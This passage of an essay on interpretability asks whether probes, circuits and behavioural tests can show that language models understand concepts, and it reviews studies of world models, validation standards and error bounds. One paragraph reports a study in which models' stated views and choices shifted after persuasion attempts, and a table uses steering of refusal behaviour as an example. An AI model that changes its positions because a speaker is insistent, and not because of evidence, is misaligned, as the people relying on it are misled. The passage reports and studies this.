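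Relying on a collection of partial rules may also be compatible with understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism puts the sum at around 92, another indicates that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The third mechanism reflects a general fact about addition, that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. The first gives the kind of estimate that de Regt expects from someone who finds a theory intelligible. Many of the patterns in Llama3-8B are cruder, and nothing ensures that they combine to give the right answer every time. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model had plenty of matching neurons for the sums it got wrong, but those neurons pushed too weakly toward the correct answer.

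### Predicting well without a coherent map

A model can also make nearly perfect predictions while representing the world poorly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how easily this can happen with a variation on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will nearly always pick a legal one.

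One proposed test uses longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks positions should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the model should allow it only where it is legal. The Othello network trained on championship games failed this kind of test.

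Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the street map has 4,580 intersections. The networks produced a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points. Their internal states also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. The networks also performed poorly when the routes required detours.

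A probe for location would have scored well here, correctly showing that the information was present, but this wouldn't establish that the network understood Manhattan's layout. That would require its states for different places to fit together into one map, and a probe that reads one location at a time doesn't test this.

Kepler could predict planets' orbits very accurately from their shapes, and Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted new ones well, then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point. The forces were wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit the network's outputs, they got a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

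The general version of the test gives a model many small, made-up tasks. In Othello, for instance, the researchers can assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games, and see how it labels others. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the label that the model gives game $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the board that the game leads to. Two scores summarise the results:

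$$R = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$S = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ is high if games that reach the same board get the same label, and $S$ is high if games that reach different boards often get different labels. A model that labelled everything 1 would have a perfect $R$ but an $S$ of zero. The Othello models grouped games more by which moves were legal next than by the board itself, which makes sense for networks that learned only to predict legal moves. This finding also limits what the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board show, since a network can use a board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something new.

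These results count against a single, unified law or map, but they don't show that the networks understood nothing. Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without Newton's forces. Extra training can also fail to draw on something a network already has. Still, too little data doesn't fully explain the missing forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that they failed to emerge in a network the size of GPT-2 even after training on 20 billion tokens. The paper looks for the cause in the assumptions built into such networks. If it is right, the failure comes from a particular design rather than from prediction in general.

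### Good and bad mechanisms together

Beckmann and Queloz accept nearly all of this. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general rules, many running at the same time. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses at least two routes. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. Another starts from the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

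In a 2025 study, Merullo and colleagues separated some of the mechanisms behind memorization and reasoning by distinguishing weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the latter suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering factual questions from memory. The model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

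A model's output sometimes depends on a worse mechanism even when the model also contains a better one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of simple arguments, whatever their subject. But a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are.

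Finding one good circuit in a model doesn't show that it understands, and finding heuristics doesn't rule that out, since people use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can override their shortcuts and they look for a few principles that explain a lot. They regard this as an important reason to trust human understanding.

This reply is sensible, but it weakens the original claim. If a model contains a general rule for addition but the rule determines the answer to only some sums, "the model understands addition" is at best true of those sums. Anyone who claims the model understands then has to specify which mechanism produced the behaviour and how often that mechanism determines the output. Studies of single circuits rarely measure this frequency in ordinary use.

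### New rules

The rules discussed so far all formed during training, so they are at most evidence of crystallized understanding. To examine fluid understanding, Beckmann and Queloz use ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test it. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "blue squares fall until they hit a red one", then apply it to a new grid. People find this intuitive, but the paper reports that language models typically have a harder time.

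That is out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version when Chollet and colleagues presented it in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

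The models can find rules that nobody showed them, though GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score on the standard setup suggests that some of the performance depends on the equipment around the model. But the scores don't show how a model finds the rules. It might form a compact rule, as the modular network did, or try many familiar transformations until one fits. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that broad success in behaviour isn't enough to distinguish a few unifying principles from many shallow heuristics. So the new scores remove their main reason for doubting that models have fluid understanding, but don't provide the kind of internal evidence they had for crystallized understanding.

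### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this approach starts in the wrong place. They criticise a common method in which researchers list the features of a mental state, look for an internal state of the model that has them, and conclude that the model has the mental state. The paper's main example is belief, but researchers can search for understanding in the same way.

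The list for belief comes from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, the philosophers whose tests with negated sentences exposed the weakness of early truth probes. In *Standards for belief representations in LLMs* (2024), they set four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the states should generally be true, at least where one would expect the model to be right.
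- **Coherence:** they should fit together. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity:** the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, from cities to chemistry.
- **Use:** the states should guide what the model does.

Friedman and Duede count the early probes' failure on negated sentences as a failure of accuracy. They think later results suggest a state that meets the accuracy and uniformity conditions, but the evidence on use remains unclear. Their main objection is that a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief, because it could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is taking something as given for some purpose. A lawyer may take it as given in court that her client was at home that night, build her case on it and keep everything she says consistent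 with it, while privately doubting it.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. A lawyer can accept an alibi in court, for example, without being willing to bet her own house on it. A probe trained on sentences labeled "true" and "false" can't make this distinction, because believed and accepted statements would get the same labels.

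The objection works against such a probe, but it is less clear that it works against internal methods in general. Researchers could run the same probe while varying the stakes, the evidence or the role the model plays, and see whether the state changes. Ying and colleagues did something similar when they tested truth probes on flattering answers. Friedman and Duede say that designing the right dataset would be a research task in itself. That is true, but a study of behaviour also needs situations in which believing and accepting lead to different results.

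### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers study what models do in varied contexts before looking inside them. They borrow the idea from a 2017 neuroscience paper, which argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, because one has to know that birds fly before asking what feathers contribute. For a language model, the context includes its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the conversation so far, all of which researchers can vary. Researchers should also prefer severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

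One of their examples is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them make a related choice, in this case between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the question, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about the subject. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had often shifted.

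That is useful to know for anyone who relies on a model over a long conversation, but it doesn't settle whether the models had beliefs. A believer should change their mind after reading good evidence, but changing it because the last speaker was insistent looks more like acceptance, or just imitation. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to vary the quality of the evidence separately from the speaker's insistence.

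Block's lookup machine would pass every typed test, however severe, which is a problem for inferring understanding from behaviour alone. Severe tests do exclude many shallow mechanisms, as when the taxi networks failed once there were detours. But two realistic mechanisms may still agree on every test anyone has run, as memorisation and the rule nearly did while the modular network was switching from one to the other. Friedman and Duede can largely avoid this problem because they mainly want to know when to trust models and how to steer them, and are willing to leave mental states aside. A researcher who wants to claim that a model understands has to address those states.

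Internal evidence currently doesn't predict a model's behaviour in new cases very well either. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to improve such predictions. Entrants get a mathematical olympiad problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will also solve variants, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. A simple probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, plus or minus 7.5 points, and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence reached 69%. These were baselines for entrants to beat, and the preliminary tests used only one eight-billion-parameter model. Still, a probe that barely distinguishes robust solutions from lucky ones is a weak basis for saying that the model understood the problem.

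### Tests of consistency

Behavioural tests can bear directly on premise 5 when they check whether abilities that go together in people also go together in models. An examiner who asks for a definition assumes that a student who gives a good one can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption often fails for language models. The models could answer questions that would normally show that a person has grasped a concept, and then misapply the concept. A model might correctly explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then write one with nine syllables in the middle line.

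On the connections account, this is a serious failure, because the link between a concept and its instances is one of the first that understanding requires. It is also what we would expect from a mix of mechanisms in which one reproduces definitions and another produces examples. But a mistake can have other causes. For example, a model that receives words as tokens may have trouble counting syllables even if it connects the definition to its own poem.

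Recent models still aren't completely consistent, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. They report that the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was consistently right over repeated tries and close variants.

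Random slips, which careful people also make, could produce a fall of that size even if the models understand the questions well. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its tries would get five out of five right only 86% of the time, because $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. If the errors instead cluster on particular questions, and appear whenever the wording changes in a particular way, a missing connection is more likely. The kind of error also matters. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where they found that extra reasoning helped much less than with text. A model that misjudges a picture of a raven may still have all the right connections between ravens, eggs and flight, just as someone who misreads a blurred sign may understand road signs perfectly well.

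## What validation would justify a claim of understanding

Each premise in the argument for understanding needs its own kind of evidence. Several recent papers propose standards, some quantitative, for matching claims to evidence.

### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Questions of association are about which things occur together when nobody intervenes. Questions of intervention are about what happens when someone changes something. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Pearl arranges the levels as a ladder because evidence from one level isn't enough on its own to answer a question at a higher one.

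Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, where a model declines to help with a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
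| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change to its activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have made it refuse this prompt | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer for networks than for people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable at present. One difficulty is that to claim the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers need to know which edit amounts to recognising harm and what else in the network to hold fixed.

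In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of the method behind it. The wording of about 53% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. This figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, coded the claims, and when it repeated the task through an automated procedure, the figure fell to 42%. The coding rules also put "encodes" on the top rung, so a paper that used the word to mean only that a probe had succeeded would count as overclaiming by two rungs. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures wording and should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

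### Estimands and identifiability

An estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if researchers could compute it exactly. For a probing study, it might be how accurately the best linear probe could predict "bird" from a model's activations. For an intervention study, it might be the average change in the model's output when researchers change the part the probe reads. Two papers on "the bird feature" can therefore have different estimands.

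Even with the right estimand, the evidence may fit several hypotheses. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart with the available tests. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and a different value for other classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

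Suppose $b$ is 1 for birds and 0 for everything else, and $n$ is 1 for words that often appear near "nest" and 0 for other words. Researchers find a state in a model whose value is

$$s = a\,b + (1 - a)\,n$$

where $a$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1, the state tracks birds, and if $a$ is 0, it tracks nests. The researchers test it on "raven", "sparrow", "trout" and "chair". For each of these words, $b$ and $n$ are equal, so $s$ equals $b$ whatever $a$ is. All values of $a$ are in the same equivalence class, and a thousand more words of this kind would not separate them. But if "penguin" rarely appears near "nest", then $b$ is 1 and $n$ is 0 for that word, so $s$ equals $a$ and a single measurement settles the question.

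Collecting more data of the same kind makes a score more precise, but it doesn't make the answer identifiable. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference between them, but looking at them and weighing them won't.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical example in which the choice between hypotheses has practical consequences. A model translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that controls the choice. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be responding to either property. If it responds to "doctor", the model has a bias about professions. If it responds to "male", it may just be marking the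 gender given in the sentence. Testing the model on sentences about female doctors would help distinguish these explanations.

### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". A validation metric measures what happened in a test, such as how much the output changed after a patch. Identification requires a reason to think the result singles out one mechanism, and that reason depends on assumptions. A large patching effect can come through a dormant pathway, as in the subspace illusion. Steering with an autoencoder feature can show that the feature affects behaviour without showing that it is one of the model's basic units. If deleting a property has no effect, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

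Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related distinction between two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A table listing the answers to all 12,769 sums would be behaviourally faithful to the network that adds on a circle, but not explanatorily faithful, because the network doesn't look up its answers. The table would still get a perfect score on any metric that compares only outputs.

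Lin and Liu examined 30 papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and an abstract rarely reveals whether the main text has a particular section. The coders' agreement on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu also searched the main texts of ten papers and again found no such section. However, only one person coded them, and six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions.

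The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want papers that make a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption were false. They take the idea from economics, where a study claiming that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took the course are comparable with those who didn't. Whether readers can find and judge the assumptions matters much more than whether a paper has a heading that reads "Identification assumptions".

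### Different circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show how much rival explanations can differ. They mainly studied GPT-2 on the kind of sentence Makelov and colleagues used, in which John gives someone a drink and the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched the connections between the model's components for a small set that could do the task with all the other connections set to zero. Then they searched again, penalizing the reuse of connections from the first set.

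The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either set. Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The sets averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20. A researcher who stopped after the first search would have had a small circuit with a perfect score and might well have called it the circuit for the task.

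Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that several such circuits are active during normal operation, each able to support the task. Their results fit this conclusion less well. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the few connections the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit can't do the task while some 30,000 other connections are also active. The search method is also designed to favour circuits whose removal damages performance.

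Chen and colleagues also found three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and they conclude that none is indispensable. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. For this task, the network seems to have a core that still works after losing one connection but not two, rather than many independent mechanisms.

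The experiments still show that more than one set of connections can be sufficient in isolation. They also show that a stricter test can narrow the choice. With a different search method, the two least similar sets shared 6.4% of their connections when they only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Different circuits could also implement the same method with different wiring. The connections account of understanding requires that a model link certain things and rely on those links, whichever components carry them. If both sets that Chen and colleagues found track who has already acted in the sentence, it can be right to say that the model tracks this, even though no single circuit is the correct one. To find out whether both sets do, researchers would have to compare their intermediate steps, because comparing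 their connections can't settle it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and stability

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives formulas for several of the properties that researchers claim for a set of components $S$. Let $M$ be the model's average performance on the behaviour in question:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{full}}} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M_{\text{full}}}$$

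Researchers calculate $M_{\text{without } S}$ by replacing the activations of $S$ with reference values, such as averages, and $M_{\text{only } S}$ by replacing all activations outside $S$ in the same way. They should repeat both tests with random sets of the same size, since removing enough of any network will damage it.

These scores can mislead if $M$ is ordinary accuracy. The first set that Chen and colleagues found has a sufficiency of 1. Its necessity is $1 - 0.462$, or about 0.54, which makes it look as if the set accounts for half of the behaviour. In fact, the model was reduced to guessing between two names. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both accuracies gives

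$$1 - \frac{0.462 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 1.08$$

so removing the set eliminated all of the model's ability at the task. The performance measure should be zero when the model has no ability.

A third formula measures specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the total effect on all the behaviours tested. For example, if the target behaviour is answering questions about where ravens lay their eggs, removing the "bird" part of an activation might lower accuracy by 30 percentage points on those questions, 5 on questions about ravens' colour and 5 on choosing between "is" and "are". The specificity would be 30/40, or 0.75. The result depends on which other behaviours the researchers test, and a short list of unrelated ones will make almost any component look specific.

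Stability across random seeds shows whether a method finds the same thing when researchers repeat it from different starting points. If run $i$ of $K$ runs finds the set $F_i$, then

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \text{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

where $\text{Align}$ measures how similar two sets are. For circuits it could be the share of connections in common, which was 0.041 for the pair that Chen and colleagues found. Low stability is a good reason not to treat one run's result as the model's own structure. High stability is weaker evidence, because a method with a consistent bias will make the same mistake every time.

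The survey sets no thresholds for these scores and acknowledges that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. A necessity score of 0.6 might be impressive for a component that makes up a thousandth of the network but unremarkable for one that makes up half.

### Error bounds

Effects measured on a sample of prompts also need margins of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each intervention test as a random draw that gives a score between 0 and 1. If $\hat\theta$ is the average over $n$ tests and $\theta$ is the true average, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

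$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so a measured effect of 0.90 could really be 0.86. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 tests.

This bound holds only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice they often check results as they arrive and may stop once the score looks good, which biases it upwards. Asiaee provides bounds that stay valid however often researchers check the results. The tighter version also uses how little the scores vary. It needed 102 tests to certify that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recover at least 90% of the model's performance on the task with Mary and John, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

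A score also depends on which interventions researchers sample. To test a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped parts of its internal state between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. Both numbers are correct, so readers learn very little from one of them unless the paper also describes the interventions.

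Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification. In GPT-2 Small, three heads recovered 0.964 of the performance and 13 heads recovered 0.972. Even narrow margins of error around these figures can't establish which set of heads, if either, is the mechanism.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

An explanation that fits the data it came from may fail elsewhere, so a natural test is whether it predicts what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on five tasks. In one, a model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had located the internal states where the model compares the price with each limit. Huang and colleagues changed irrelevant details, such as replacing the dollar sign with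 a lira sign, and tried to predict which answers would still be right.

Their best method copies the state that should carry the comparison from the new prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If these runs now give the model's answer to the new prompt, the state is playing its usual role, and the method predicts that the answer is right. This improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on probes chosen without regard to causal role. Knowing the mechanism helped most when conditions changed, since on familiar inputs the new methods did about as well as confidence scores or slightly better.

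*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a good prediction doesn't require a correct account of the mechanism. The researchers trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

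In some networks, attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types worked against the rule. The attention pattern was therefore a sign that a network would apply the rule, but it did not show that the heads carried the rule out.

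Successful prediction therefore supports a claim about which rule a model follows more than a claim about which component implements that rule. Li and colleagues could also check their sign against 270 networks whose behaviour on new strings they had measured. Researchers studying a single large model have no such set of networks for comparison.

Some of the single-layer networks judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. These networks classified the ordinary strings almost perfectly, even though the same rule would have failed on many of them. Testing the networks on more ordinary strings could not have revealed how they judged the new ones.

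### Scoring the methods

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge several families of methods by these standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |

A fourth family, models built to predict through expert-labelled concepts, also fails to meet at least one standard. The standards are sensible, because a claim about a neuron can't help anyone find a fault if no result could count against it, and a finding that disappears when someone repeats the analysis may have been noise.

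The scores are the paper's overall judgements, not measurements, and those for attention seem too harsh. Clark and colleagues claimed that a particular head in BERT links direct objects to their verbs, and their test on labelled sentences could have shown that claim to be false. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make successful predictions. Falsifiability depends more on the claim than on the method. "This head captures grammar" is hard to refute unless it is made more specific, for example as "this head picks the right verb for at least 80% of direct objects in new sentences".

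### Five claims and the evidence they need

The following standards for the five premises combine these proposals with the controls that earlier studies used. Z is the property in question.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Z is decodable | A stated kind of probe predicts Z on new examples better than the most common answer does | With enough data, no probe of that kind beats this baseline |
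| The result is not an artefact | Scores are much lower with shuffled labels, in an untrained model and when only surface cues are available | One of these controls does about as well |
| The model uses Z | Edits within the normal range change a named behaviour as predicted, equally large random edits don't, and the effect follows the model's normal route | The behaviour stays the same under edits that demonstrably change Z everywhere the model could read it |
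| The state represents Z | The state and the behaviour follow Z when Z and its correlates come apart, and errors in the state explain errors in the behaviour | They follow a correlate instead |
| The model understands Z | The state has links to related states, and the model relies on these links in new cases and in several kinds of task | The model relies on stored answers, or abilities that depend on the same link repeatedly come apart |

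A claim that a model uses information is harder to refute than a claim that the information can be decoded from it, because a single failed edit is weak evidence against use. The last row depends on the connections account.

The steps also add up. If a reader thinks each claim is 90% likely to be true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

This number shows how an argument made of five fairly strong steps can give only modest support to its conclusion. It isn't the probability that the model understands Z, because that claim could be true for reasons the experiments missed.

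### An audit of the raven claim

Direct evidence that "bird" can be decoded from the embedding of "raven" is limited. Herasimchyk and colleagues report only averages. Kinds were among the easiest properties to decode with the separate probes that Oneata and colleagues trained, so a probe for "bird" would probably succeed on "raven". Researchers could test this easily by training the probe on nouns other than "raven" and reporting its result on "raven".

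For the second claim, Herasimchyk and colleagues found that real properties scored well above shuffled ones, so the structure of the norms can't fully explain the scores. But that comparison is an average, so "bird" needs its own control, which would give the label to the same number of randomly chosen nouns. Researchers should also leave out names such as "blackbird", because the tokenizer may split off "bird" as a separate piece, which the probe could then detect. With these precautions, the first two claims should be easy to test.

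Herasimchyk and colleagues didn't intervene on BERT, so evidence that a model uses the information has to come from elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who swapped the part of the activations that encodes category membership. This usually changed the models' answers about "daxable" robins as predicted, which is good evidence that the models use category membership to decide which things share a new property. But the swaps worked best in later layers, so they don't show that any model uses what a probe reads from the embedding of "raven".

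Current evidence stops at the fourth claim. The swaps worked less often when similarity and category membership conflicted, which suggests that the state mixes the two. A state that represents birds should separate penguins from bats. If it misclassifies one of them, the model should make the corresponding mistake about eggs or feathers, and correcting the state should correct the answer.

The models' behaviour gives the fifth claim some support, since they extended the made-up property to robins, but this is only one kind of inference. A stronger study would trace the link from "bird" to hatching inside a model, show that the model relies on it to answer a question about a raven's egg, and check whether the same link works for a species that is rare in the training data.

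A careful researcher could therefore write that "bird" is probably decodable from the embedding of "raven", and that some language models use a mix of category membership and similarity to predict which things share a new property. These models may also understand that ravens are birds, but the internal evidence doesn't yet show that they do.

### Is usefulness enough?

Supporters of pragmatic interpretability could object that methods should be judged by progress on measurable tasks instead of by these standards. Joshi and colleagues mention that chess grandmasters played better after researchers taught them concepts extracted from a chess program. The grandmasters didn't need to know whether those concepts were identifiable.

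Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would lead to success on the first and failure on the second. They give the example of edits to a model's facts that stop working when someone rephrases the question. An engineer who knows only that an edit worked on the test questions cannot predict this failure.

The pragmatic view is right that a tool can be worth using whatever it detects. For example, a probe that catches most harmful requests can be useful if its error rate is known and conditions stay much the same. But usefulness alone doesn't support a claim of understanding, since a smoke alarm is useful without understanding anything about fire.

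A philosophical version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they judge a scientific concept by the predictions it allows, not by whether it describes something real. Some philosophers of mind take the same view of beliefs. Applied to understanding, this view would mean that a model understands ravens if assuming it does is the best way to predict its behavior. That standard is coherent, but it belongs with the performance account, so it can't justify inferring understanding directly from a successful probe.

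### Do we ask as much of people?

The other objection is that people don't have to pass tests like these to count as understanding something. If a girl can explain why ravens build nests and work out what would happen if one laid its eggs on bare rock, people will say that she understands, even though nobody has edited her neurons and neuroscientists couldn't fill in the table for her.

The objection is right that internal evidence isn't the only way to support a claim of understanding. Someone who accepts the performance account can use varied and difficult behavioural tests, for models as well as people. But we have additional evidence about people, because humans have similar brains and learn in similar ways, and long experience shows which of their abilities usually go together. A language model can have some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people, so the same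 exam result is weaker evidence that the model understands.

The standards in the table apply to arguments from a system's internals, and scientists hold claims about brains to similar standards. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the thousands of comparisons involved, the analysis found "activity" in the salmon's brain. Researchers need the same correction when they search thousands of a model's neurons for one that responds to birds.

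The objection does count against the strictest reading of the fourth claim. The experiments with robins and penguins showed that people also mix similarity with category membership. It would be unfair to require a model to separate the two more cleanly than a person who plainly understands what a bird is. A fairer test would give people and models the same questions about penguins, bats and ravens, and compare their mistakes.
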